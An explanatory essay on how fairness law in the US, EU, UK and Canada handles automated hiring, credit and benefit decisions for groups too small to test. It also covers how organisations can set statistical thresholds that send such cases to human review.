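A human stage can hide a problem with the software, because agencies usually look at the whole process first. If the final selection rates show no adverse impact, they generally don't expect the employer to examine each step. Suppose software passes 60% of majority applicants and 40% of minority applicants to managers, who then hire 30% of the majority applicants they see and 45% of the minority applicants. Both groups end up with an 18% chance of a job, but the software rejected a larger share of minority applicants before managers could consider them.

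### Leaving small groups out

Under the Guidelines, employers should also look for adverse impact at least once a year, but only on groups that make up at least 2% of the local labour force or of the relevant workforce (Code of Federal Regulations, 2016). In an area with a million workers, a group of 19,000 could fall outside the yearly check. Small employers don't need to keep records by race or national origin if one group makes up more than 98% of the local labour force (Code of Federal Regulations, 2000).

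New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. The auditor compares selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The city's rules allow the auditor to leave out of these comparisons any category that makes up less than 2% of the data.

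New York's version is better in one respect, because an excluded group still appears in the published summary. The auditor has to justify the exclusion, and the summary must give the number of applicants in the category and their selection rate. Anyone can then work out the ratio, though they may not realize how unreliable it is. The law also sets no minimum ratio that a tool has to reach, so even groups included in the audit are guaranteed only that their results will be published.

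A percentage is a poor way to decide whether a group is large enough to test, because statistical uncertainty depends mainly on the number of people:

| Applications in the audit | Size of group | Share of data | May the auditor leave it out? | Uncertainty in a 50% selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 8 | 2% | No | About 30 points either way |
| 4,000,000 | 79,000 | Just under 2% | Yes | About 0.3 points either way |

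Because the rule sets a minimum share, it can require an auditor to report a nearly meaningless ratio for eight people but allow the auditor to ignore 79,000 people whose treatment would be easy to measure. A minimum number of people would be easier to defend. The minimum share works even less well when an audit combines characteristics such as ethnicity and sex. If an ethnic group makes up 3% of applicants, half of them women, the auditor has to include the group as a whole but may leave out both its men and its women because each falls below the minimum. Discrimination against the women alone could then go unreported.

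### Combining years and employers

When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the Guidelines let agencies consider evidence from a longer period, or from elsewhere if an employer used the procedure in the same way under similar circumstances. This is more useful than leaving the group out, because someone might be able to find the missing evidence.

Collecting enough data to test a small group can take years. If an employer's software selected 3 of 8 minority applicants and 50 of 100 others every year, the difference would become statistically significant only after about nine years. Few employers would use the same software for that long, and if the supplier changed the model during that time, the earlier results would come from a different procedure. Proof after nine years would also come too late to help anyone the software had wrongly rejected in the first year.

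New York allows an audit to combine data from several employers that use the same tool, which is faster than waiting for one employer to collect enough. An employer can rely on a combined audit only if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. If there isn't enough historical data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data instead, but must explain why and describe where the data came from. Test data can show how the tool responds to invented or recruited applicants, who may differ from real ones.

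The main danger of pooling is that opposite errors cancel out. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports on a Stanford study of 4 million applications for 1,700 positions, all screened by one supplier's software. When the researchers applied the four-fifths rule to each position separately, they found disparities that the overall averages had hidden. Among Black applicants, 26% had applied for at least one position where the software disadvantaged their racial group, as had 15% of Asian applicants.

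Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Dunham that a model might favour a group for warehouse jobs and disadvantage it for finance jobs. Suppose the software selects 60 of 100 Black applicants for warehouse jobs and 20 of 100 for finance jobs, while selecting 40 of 100 other applicants for each. Overall, the software selects 40% of each group. An auditor who saw only the overall rates would find them equal, although Black applicants for finance jobs were half as likely as others to be selected.

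Looking at each position separately solves this problem for large groups but leaves even less data on small ones. Positions in the Stanford study attracted about 2,350 applications on average. A group that submitted 1% of the applications would have about 24 for an average position, and far fewer for an unpopular one. An auditor could pool data from similar jobs only, such as several kinds of warehouse work, but would have to assume the software treats the group in much the same way for all of them.

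### Plans to withdraw the US Guidelines

These protections may soon weaken. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion published in June, concluded that the Guidelines are unconstitutional. Title VII is the main federal law against employment discrimination. Under disparate-impact liability, an employer can be liable for a practice that disadvantages a group, even unintentionally.

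The opinion argues that employers who fear liability for unequal results will make decisions based on race to avoid those results. It would therefore limit liability to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. A claimant would also have to prove that the specific practice caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative would cause a smaller one. A group of eight applicants would rarely provide enough evidence for the first step, so small groups would lose more from this change than large ones.

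A government rule that required employers to send applicants from small ethnic groups to a human reviewer would make the applicants' treatment depend on race. The Office of Legal Counsel would presumably object to it by the same reasoning. In the UK, a trigger based on ethnicity similarly raises the question of direct discrimination.

The opinion didn't repeal anything and noted that the Guidelines were still in effect. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, planned to issue a final rule in November 2026 withdrawing its interpretive guidelines, effective January 2027, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations effective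 July 31, according to NT Lakis.

Ogletree Deakins says that withdrawing the Guidelines wouldn't change Title VII. Private claimants and state agencies could still bring disparate-impact cases, and courts might still find the old methods persuasive. The commission also said the withdrawal wouldn't affect how other agencies apply the Guidelines.

A second proposal, which may matter more for small groups, would end the requirement that employers keep records that allow their selection procedures to be analysed by race, sex and ethnicity. An employer that needs nine years of data to detect a disparity can't collect them after a claimant complains, so without these records, testing a small group could become impossible rather than just difficult.

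### What the EU asks of developers

The EU's AI Act deals with the problem earlier, by regulating the data that developers use. It treats hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits as high-risk uses. Under Article 10, the data for training and testing a high-risk system must be relevant and "sufficiently representative", with suitable statistical properties for the people the system will be used on. Developers must also check for biases that could lead to discrimination, and identify gaps in their data and ways to address them.

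Representative data can still contain too few people from a small group to test whether decisions about them are fair. If a minority makes up 0.3% of a bank's customers, a representative sample of 10,000 includes about 30 of them. The bank could collect data on more of them, but Article 10 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum number. It also doesn't require a human to decide these customers' applications if the bank can't get enough data. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems regardless of the size of the groups they affect.

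Article 10 is more useful when a dataset includes members of a group but doesn't record that they belong to it. It allows developers to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems, but only when this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and, in some cases, to other kinds of AI. The same package proposed delaying the Act's high-risk requirements, which were due to apply from August 2026.

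One of the safeguards could make small groups harder to study. Developers must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias or reached the end of the retention period, whichever comes first. This sensibly protects people who have disclosed their ethnicity or a disability. But a bank that sees four good payers a year from a minority would need almost nine years to collect data on 35, and it might struggle to justify keeping their ethnicity data for that long.

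The details of testing will depend partly on prEN 18283, a draft European standard on bias that opened for public comment in October 2026. Napolitano (2026) reports in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means* that the draft requires developers to identify the groups at risk, starting from the characteristics listed in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Developers must then choose and justify a measure of bias for each risk and, before running any tests, decide how much error they will tolerate. The Charter's list includes language and membership of a national minority, which a bank's files may not record.

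Setting the limit in advance prevents a developer from seeing a bad result and then declaring it acceptable. The draft also puts the burden on the developer to show that the system is acceptable. This is the pessimist's test, the opposite of the presumption in the US Guidelines.

A system can't pass such a test for a very small group if the developer accounts for statistical uncertainty. Suppose a bank decides that its system may wrongly refuse at most 10% of good payers in any group. Even if the system makes no mistakes, the bank needs to test at least 35 good payers from a group before the 95% Wilson interval stays below 10%. With 20, the interval extends to 16%, so the system fails even if it approves all of them.

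The bank would then have a strong reason to have people decide the group's cases instead of the system. But there would be easier ways to comply. Developers choose their own tolerances, so the bank could raise its limit to 17%, and 20 correct decisions would be enough. It could also test the minority together with a larger group, which would bring back the problem of errors that cancel out.

Outsiders may not notice either choice. Napolitano points out that most high-risk systems don't need an external audit before use, and that the record of these choices stays between the developer and the authorities. The draft requires tests of a system's data and output but only recommends testing its real-world outcomes. This is a significant weakness for small groups, because tracking real outcomes for years may be the only way to collect enough cases.

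### Relying on a human final decision

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions uses machine learning to look for fraud in requests for Universal Credit advances, which are loans to people waiting for their first benefit payment. Staff review the requests that the model flags. In its 2023 report on the department's accounts, the National Audit Office found that the department had only a limited ability to test for unfair effects on protected groups. One reason was that claimants don't always answer the optional questions about their background.

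In December 2024 the *Guardian* reported on an internal fairness analysis of the model, which the department had disclosed under freedom of information law. The analysis found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department hadn't analysed several other characteristics, including race, sex, religion and sexual orientation. It nevertheless said the model raised no immediate concerns about discrimination, partly because a human still made the final decision on whether to pay someone.

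The department offered human decisions as reassurance while it lacked evidence about protected groups, but this was not a fallback designed for small groups. Staff reviewed flagged requests from everyone, and the reassurance also covered groups for which the analysis had found disparities. The unexamined groups also weren't all small. Many benefit claimants are women, so a shortage of people can't explain the missing analysis by sex.

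The missing information also made it harder to check officials' decisions for bias. If the department doesn't know claimants' ethnicity, it can't tell whether officials wrongly refuse more people from one ethnic group than from another.

Even if officials made no mistakes, some of the harm would remain. Suppose the model flags 10% of honest claimants from one group and 5% of honest claimants from everyone else, and officials eventually approve all of them. No honest claimant is denied money, but those in the first group are still twice as likely to be investigated and wait longer for a loan they may need for food or rent. To prevent this, people would have to decide whom to investigate as well as whom to pay.

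## What the law requires of human review

Many people already have a legal right to human review of an automated decision about them. The right may depend on how much the decision affects them, how risky the system is, or whether they appeal. None of the main rules in the EU, the UK, the US or Canada grants this right on the grounds that an organisation has too little data on the person's group, so members of a tiny minority can get human review only on the same terms as everyone else.

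### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example in the regulation's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

There are three exceptions. A bank may fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, a law authorises it, or the applicant has explicitly consented. When a bank relies on contract or consent, the applicant can still obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

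Article 22 leads to two kinds of human review. If no exception applies, a person must take part in the decision before an applicant is refused. If the bank relies on the contract or consent exception, the system can decide first, and an officer reviews the case only if the applicant asks.

Neither kind depends on how well the bank has tested its system, so an applicant from a group with thirty past borrowers has the same rights as one from a group with thirty thousand.

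The EU may soon change the article. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed signs that the member states had dropped the proposed changes to the article's structure (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). A later compromise, explained in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), kept the prohibition with its limited exceptions and clarified that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would make it easier for banks to automate loan decisions and limit human review to applicants who ask for it.

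The member states agreed their negotiating position on the package on 21 October 2026. A few days later, Rijo (2026) reported in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that Parliament had not yet adopted a position. Negotiations can't begin until it does, so the existing Article 22 still applies.

### When a person's involvement counts

A bank can't avoid Article 22 by having an officer click "confirm" on every refusal. Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities require human oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and they require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision.

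*Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority (AP), turns this test into practical advice. Reviewers should consider everything relevant to the decision, including facts the system didn't use. If they aren't free to do this, the decision may still count as solely automated. The draft also covers reviewers' workload and training, and the order in which they see information.

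AP's examples are mistakes that an attentive person could spot. An algorithm might treat an unusually large amount as a sign of fraud when someone has misplaced a comma. It might mark a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late on the day of a dental appointment. AP also warns that reviewers have their own biases, and that avoiding these can be a reason to use an algorithm.

A shortage of data on a minority is harder for a reviewer to fix than a gap in one applicant's file. A loan officer can phone an applicant to ask about a blank field, but she can't learn from the call whether a missed rent payment predicts default as reliably in the applicant's community as it does elsewhere.

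The EU's Court of Justice has considered human involvement in two important cases. The first concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that supplies lenders with scores for how likely people are to repay. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. In December 2023 the court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract.

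Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, take the judgment to mean that human involvement must be capable of influencing the outcome. If a bank's fallback is to send minority applicants to an officer, but it also gives her a score bought from another company and she nearly always follows it, the applicants have probably still had an automated decision. In the American hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues, people shown strongly one-sided recommendations followed them about 90% of the time. A court could easily conclude that a lender whose officers followed the score that often was drawing strongly on it.

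The other case, from 2022, concerned airline passenger records. Police units run these records through software to look for people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and an officer has to review each match before anyone acts on it. This review matters because at least five out of six people the software identified in 2018 and 2019 were false matches. The court held that governments must give reviewers "clear and precise rules capable of providing guidance and support". Reviewers must also check that the automated processing doesn't discriminate.

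This comes closer than Article 22 to using human review to protect groups, but a match still triggers the review, rather than a lack of evidence. A reviewer who sees one match at a time also can't tell whether the software flags members of a small minority too often.

It can be just as hard to tell whether the human review is meaningful. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, cites an audit of a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. Police followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. They may have had good reasons to agree with it, or they may have stopped using their own judgment.

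Suppose a loan officer handles forty applications from a minority and departs from the system's score in two of them. Her agreement rate is 95%, with a Wilson interval from about 83% to 99%, so in the long run she might disagree with the system in anywhere from one case in seventy to one in six. An auditor can't judge from this rate alone whether her involvement is genuine, and would have to look at how much time she had, what she read and what reasons she gave.

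### What the AI Act will require

Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but it doesn't apply yet. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the requirements for systems used in areas such as credit and employment from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. For AI built into products that EU safety law covers, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

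The Act divides responsibility for oversight. The company that develops a system has to design it so that people can oversee it. The organisation that uses it, such as a bank, has to assign the task to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
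- decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it

The Act requires that an overseer be *able* to do these things, which is much weaker than a right to a human decision. A bank could comply by having one well-trained person oversee thousands of automated loan decisions, without anyone reading a particular applicant's file. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. For most uses of these systems, two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, regardless of how much test data there is on the matched person's group.

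Corrêa and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't make clear how long human intervention should last or what should trigger it. It also gives the developer most of the responsibility for designing the oversight measures, although the bank knows more about its applicants. A developer might build software that always displays the score before the officer has read the file. The bank then couldn't offer minority applicants an independent human decision. Corrêa and colleagues recommend software that lets each organisation choose its own triggers, and discussions between developer and user before the system goes live.

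### Whether oversight serves fairness

Under the AI Act, human oversight should prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination. Corrêa and colleagues describe three ways human oversight could make decisions fairer. Overseers could correct a system's bias. They could give victims someone to hold responsible, since nobody can hold software liable. They could also bring empathy to a decision, as when a teacher learns that a student is doing badly because she is caring for her siblings.

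The argument about bias is weakest for the smallest groups, because an overseer may have as little information about them as the system has and can't detect a pattern from a few cases.

Accountability doesn't depend on the size of the group. Requiring a bank to name someone who answers for a refusal helps the only applicant from a minority as much as it helps anyone else. But the named person may have had little power over the outcome. Corrêa and colleagues call appointed overseers the "last and weakest link" and want the organisation to take more of the responsibility. Giving it more responsibility would also partly answer Green's objection that human oversight shifts the blame for a bad system.

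Empathy doesn't depend on group size either, because it concerns one person's circumstances. An officer who learns why an applicant missed a payment can take this into account without knowing anything about the rest of the applicant's group. This helps applicants from the majority just as much, so it is a reason to offer human review to everyone with unusual circumstances rather than to single out small groups.

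The EDPS paper is more sceptical about oversight. It offers practical advice and no legal interpretation, and it adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research. Overseers need:

- a means of intervening and overriding the system
- access to the information required to evaluate its decisions
- the freedom to override it when appropriate
- intentions that fit the role, such as a real commitment to fair decisions

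Organisations often fail to meet these conditions. In Poland, a system used from 2014 to 2019 sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers had the authority to change the result, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients, staff were supposed to check automated debt notices, but many didn't do so properly because they were judged on the number of notices rather than their accuracy.

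An organisation can fix heavy workloads and bad targets, but the condition about information is harder to meet for a very small group, because the information needed to evaluate the system's decisions about that group doesn't exist. The bank can give the officer more time and the power to overrule the system, but it can't tell her how often the system is wrong about people like this applicant.

The EDPS also warns against assuming that systems will hand over unusual cases automatically. A system may not detect that it can't handle a case, and even if it does, it may have no way to pass the case on. The paper suggests that a welfare system should alert an official when, for example, someone's records conflict with the income they declared. Software can detect such a conflict, but if it has no data on ethnicity, it can't detect that nobody has tested it on the claimant's ethnic group. Someone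 has to find this out beforehand and design the process to account for it.

Checking a sample of decisions is a poor substitute for reviewing every one. The EDPS notes that errors may go unnoticed in the cases nobody selects, especially if the system performs badly for particular groups. If a benefits office checks a random 1% of its decisions, there is a 67% chance that it will check none from a group of forty claimants. If it checks 5%, the chance is still 13%. The EDPS recommends samples that represent different groups, and closer checks where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

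Critics of the human fallback could also quote the paper's warning that oversight should "complement, not compensate for" a system's weaknesses. This is a strong objection to using a doubtful system and expecting officers to catch its mistakes. The objection is weaker if officers decide without the system, because there are then no automated mistakes to catch.

### The UK after February 2026

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The new safeguards have been in force since 5 February 2026. An organisation can now fully automate most significant decisions without relying on one of the three exceptions. It must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention, so most people get human review only if they ask for it.

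The rules are stricter for decisions based on sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health. A bank generally can't fully automate these decisions without the person's explicit consent or a legal basis that includes a substantial public interest. As a result, a system that uses ethnicity is more likely to need a human decision-maker than one that ignores it, even if a lack of ethnicity data has kept anyone from checking the second system for bias against small groups.

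Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, first published its guidance on AI in 2020, under the old rules. Under that guidance, reviewers should weigh the system's recommendation against other factors, and they need the authority and competence to go against it. Neither the Article 22A test nor the guidance depends on how much data there is on the person's group.

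### "Fallback and escalation" in the United States

The White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* came close to the idea of a human fallback. It said people should have access to a human through "a fallback and escalation process" if a system failed, made an error, or produced a result they wanted to contest. It also said they should be able to opt out of an automated system where appropriate. In sensitive areas such as criminal justice and health, it said a human should consider any high-risk decision before it took effect.

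One of the White House's examples is the software that many US election offices use to compare the signature on a postal ballot with the one on file. The software is less reliable for some voters, including disabled people, people with short or hyphenated names and people who have changed their name. At least 24 states had laws that let voters correct their ballot if the software wrongly rejected it.

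These laws let every rejected voter correct the problem, so nobody has to know which groups the software serves badly. Groups with more wrongful rejections use the procedure more. A bank could copy this by having a person check every refusal. But this approach puts a greater burden on the groups the software serves badly, because their members have to go through the extra step more often.

The Blueprint also said that the fallback should produce equitable outcomes compared with the automated system. This was sensible, but an organisation can't verify it for a group of forty people, because there is too little data to test either the fallback or the automated system on them.

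The Blueprint was never binding, and it is now available only in an archive. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which sets policy for federal agencies, issued memorandum M-25-21. Under it, agencies that use "high-impact" AI should, where practicable, give the people affected timely human review and a chance to appeal. The memorandum covers only the government's own use of AI, so it doesn't help someone a bank or private employer has turned down.

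California goes further for private companies. Its privacy regulator adopted rules on automated decision-making technology in 2025, and companies already using it for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover decisions about jobs, housing, education, health care and lending, but much of the data banks hold is exempt under a federal financial privacy law.

People can generally opt out of these automated decisions. But a company doesn't have to offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. The rules apply only where technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. For human involvement to count, the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

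Under one of California's exceptions, an employer needn't offer an opt-out from a tool that assesses applicants' ability to do the job, as long as the tool works for its purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. An employer with eight applicants from a minority group can't show whether its tool discriminates against them. If the employer had to prove that it didn't, the exception would fail for lack of evidence and applicants could opt out. But applicants would lack evidence too if they had to prove discrimination. The rules don't say what happens when a group is too small to test.

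### Canada's impact levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments. Before using a system, a department fills in a scored questionnaire about the system's purpose, data and likely effects. The score puts the system at one of four impact levels. Systems at the two lower levels can make decisions without direct human involvement, but at the two higher levels, where the effects may be hard or impossible to reverse, a human must make the final decision.

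This protects people who would never think to appeal. But the impact level applies to the whole system. Software that makes low-impact decisions for a department can decide a case without human involvement even if it has not been tested on that person's group. When a system's decisions have a very high impact, a human must decide every case, including the kinds on which the system has a long and excellent record.

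### The triggers compared

| Rule | What brings in a human | Must the person ask? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A significant effect on the person | Only under the contract and consent exceptions | In force |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | A significant effect on the person | Usually | In force |
| AI Act, Article 14 | A high-risk use | No, but nobody has to review each case | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
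| US Blueprint | System failure, error, appeal or opt-out | Usually | Archived, never binding |
| California's rules | A significant decision without human involvement | Yes | Existing users must comply by January 2027 |
| Canada's Directive | A high impact level | No | In force for federal departments |

None of these triggers depends on whether evidence is missing. The effect of a refused loan is much the same whichever group the applicant belongs to, and the level of risk is usually the same for everyone the system assesses. An applicant has to suspect that something is wrong before she appeals, but the bank won't normally have told her that it never tested its system on people like her. A failure leads to review only if someone notices it, which is least likely in a group whose error rate nobody can measure.

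### Making missing evidence count

For missing evidence to have legal consequences, an organisation would have to identify and record the groups for which it can't test fairness. A rule would then have to set those consequences, such as a human decision that the applicant doesn't need to ask for. The organisation would also need a lawful way to know who belongs to those groups.

Guidance under the AI Act could do much to ensure human review where there is too little data on a group. The Act requires that an overseer understand a system's limitations and be able to decide not to use it in a particular situation. A lack of test data on a minority is such a limitation, and it matters when a member of that minority applies. The Act also requires developers' instructions to describe, where appropriate, how the system performs for specific groups. The Commission could issue guidelines saying that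 developers should list the groups they couldn't test, and that organisations using the system should have a procedure for those cases. Corrêa and colleagues already look to such guidelines, and to technical standards, because the Act doesn't specify what should trigger human review.

A careful bank might follow guidelines that recommend human review for applicants from groups with too little data to test for fairness. But only legislation could give those applicants a right to review that they could enforce in court. Under the GDPR, a bank that relies on contract or consent to automate a decision must offer at least human intervention. Data protection authorities could therefore recommend automatic human review for these groups as an extra safeguard, but they couldn't extend it to decisions that Article 22 doesn't cover.

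In the UK, ministers can add to the required safeguards by regulation, without a new Act of Parliament. Canada's government could change its own directive, for example by adding a question about untested groups to the scored questionnaire. But a worse score would move the whole system to a higher level, so humans would have to make the final decision for everyone, not just for the small group.

The hardest problem for guidance to solve is identifying members of the group. Ethnicity is sensitive data under the GDPR. The AI Act lets developers use it to detect and correct bias (the 2026 amendments moved this permission from Article 10 to a new Article 4a), but the permission doesn't clearly cover a bank using ethnicity to decide who handles an application. Sending people to a separate process because of their ethnicity may also be direct discrimination under the UK's Equality Act.

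A bank could avoid both problems by telling every applicant which groups it hasn't been able to test, and offering a human decision to anyone who wants one. It wouldn't have to record anyone's ethnicity, and applicants from the majority would have the same choice. But applicants would again have to ask, and if many people from the majority did, minority applicants could wait longer for a loan officer.

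## How to write a threshold and an escalation rule

Since the law doesn't make missing evidence a reason for human review, an organisation that wants this fallback has to write the rule itself. A bank, for example, has to specify what triggers sending an application to a loan officer, what the officer sees, how quickly she must decide, and when the software may take over.

The bank could base the trigger on the size of the applicant's group, on the highest error rate it can't rule out for that group, on a fairness test built into the system's training, or on the system's uncertainty about the individual applicant.

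### A fixed group size

The simplest rule is to escalate every group with fewer than, say, 100 past borrowers. Staff can apply it before anyone has tested the system, and a developer can't get round it by choosing a convenient statistic. But the number is arbitrary, and the rule doesn't depend on how well the system performs. The system would go on deciding cases for a group in which it wrongly refused 30 of 110 good payers, while an officer would take over for a group in which it approved all 90 good payers.

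A bank can't settle its threshold by borrowing a round number from statistics. Ferrara and colleagues switch to a Bayesian test when there are fewer than 30 favourable or unfavourable decisions inside or outside the group, because their large-sample formula becomes unreliable below that number. That cutoff has nothing to do with how much unfairness a bank should tolerate. A minimum share of the data, like the 2% in US hiring rules, is an even worse basis for the threshold.

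It is also easy to count people the test can't use. If a group has 100 past borrowers, 30 of whom defaulted, and the bank trained its system on two thirds of the other 70, only about 23 borrowers who repaid are left for the test.

### An upper bound on the error rate

A better rule starts from the error rate that the bank is willing to tolerate. Suppose it decides that its system may wrongly refuse at most 10% of good payers in any group, and that it wants to be 95% confident of this before the system decides a group's cases. It tests the system on n good payers from the group and counts the refusals, k. It then finds the rate U at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing k refusals or fewer:

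Σ (i = 0 to k) C(n, i) Uⁱ (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people out of n. U is the upper bound on the group's true rate, and the group passes if U is no higher than 10%. Here are the results for three groups with the same observed rate:

| Good payers tested | Wrongly refused | Observed rate | Upper bound | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 100 | 5% | 5.9% | The system |
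| 200 | 10 | 5% | 8.3% | The system |
| 40 | 2 | 5% | 14.9% | A loan officer |

Suppose the true rate of wrongful refusals is 5% in all three groups. A group of 200 then has about an 80% chance of passing, but a group of 40 has only a 13% chance, because a single wrongful refusal makes it fail. The bank will therefore send many small groups to an officer even though the system serves them well. In return, a group of 40 with a true rate of 15% has less than a 1% chance of passing.

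Some groups are too small to pass at all. If there are no refusals, the formula becomes (1 − U)ⁿ = 0.05, so for a limit L the group needs at least

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − L)

For a limit of 10%, this is 29 good payers with no refusals. (The Wilson interval gave 35 earlier because it was two-sided, with only a 2.5% chance of error on each side.) A group needs 46 good payers if it has one refusal and 61 if it has two. With no refusals, a limit of 5% would take 59 good payers and a limit of 20% would take 14. The bank still has a minimum group size, but now derives it from its tolerance for error.

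This is the pessimist's test that Himmelreich and colleagues describe, and it gives the bank a reason to collect data, since more cases usually lower the upper bound. They warn that the optimist's test can reward an organisation for not collecting data, because a system passes until there is enough data to prove it bad. In their experiments on 18 datasets, however, more data generally improved the optimist's result too.

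The bank also needs a lower bound, because failing the test doesn't show that the system treats a group badly. If the lower bound is above 10%, the system is clearly over the limit and the bank should repair or withdraw it. If the limit falls between the two bounds, as it does for the group of 40, whose lower bound is about 1%, the question is unresolved and the case for escalation applies.

Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, develop tests for proving that a disparity exceeds a tolerance. They use a strict test for formal findings, where a false accusation is harmful, and a more sensitive one for early warnings, where missing a real problem is worse. A bank could use the sensitive test to decide which systems to investigate. But if neither test flags a group, that doesn't show the group is treated fairly, because the starting assumption in both is that the disparity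 is acceptable.

### Testing for a gap between groups

A limit of 10% for every group would allow the system to wrongly refuse 2% of the majority's good payers and 6% of a minority's. Detecting a difference between groups usually takes far more data than checking a limit. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, provide a formula. For two groups of equal size it becomes

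n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂ − t)²

Here p₁ is the higher of the two rates, p₂ is the lower, and t is the gap the bank tolerates. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real gap.

If the rates are 15% and 10% and the bank tolerates no gap, it needs about 680 good payers from each group. If it tolerates a gap of 2 points, it needs about 1,900 from each. When the majority group is very large, the bank knows that group's rate almost exactly, so the second term in the square brackets drops out. It then needs about 400 good payers from the minority group if it tolerates no gap.

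These figures cover only good payers, so the number of applicants has to be larger. In an example with US census data, Singh and colleagues found that comparing true positive rates took about 1.6 times as many people as comparing approval rates.

A bank with 200 good payers from a minority may therefore be able to show that the system wrongly refuses fewer than 10% of them, but it can't reliably tell whether they are refused one and a half times as often as the majority. This is a practical reason to base the trigger on a fixed limit and to report gaps only for larger groups. There is also a moral reason. Himmelreich and colleagues point out that a fixed limit expresses the idea that everyone should be treated well enough, rather than equally well. Someone who thinks fairness requires equality will find this inadequate, and no test on a small group can satisfy them.

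### A test built into training

Fixed sizes and upper bounds apply to a finished system. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, put the test inside the training procedure. Their Seldonian algorithms, named after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, return a model only if it passes a test that the user has specified. The user chooses a measure of bad behaviour, g, and an acceptable probability of failure, δ. The designer of the algorithm must then ensure that

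Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

D is the data and a(D) is the algorithm's result from it. For the bank, g could be the minority's wrongful refusal rate minus 10%, and δ could be 5%. In one example, the researchers' own guide, UMass' *AI Safety*, requires men's and women's false negative rates to differ by at most 10 percentage points.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the data into two parts, D₁ and D₂.
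2. Use D₁ to choose one candidate model that predicts well and seems likely to pass the test.
3. Use D₂ to calculate an upper bound on g for this candidate.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is zero or less. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

The test needs separate data because the search in step 2 may consider thousands of models, and some of them will look fair on D₁ by luck. D₂ played no part in choosing the model, so the choice does not bias the test. A developer who kept testing new candidates on D₂ until one passed would lose this protection. If ten unfair candidates each had an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be about 40%.

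Thomas and colleagues tried this on the records of 43,303 Brazilian students, predicting university grades from nine entrance exams. Three standard methods overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's, with a difference of about 0.3 points on a four-point scale. The Seldonian versions kept it within 0.05. When predicting whether a student's average would be above 3.0, only the Seldonian algorithms reliably enforced all five definitions of fairness in the experiment.

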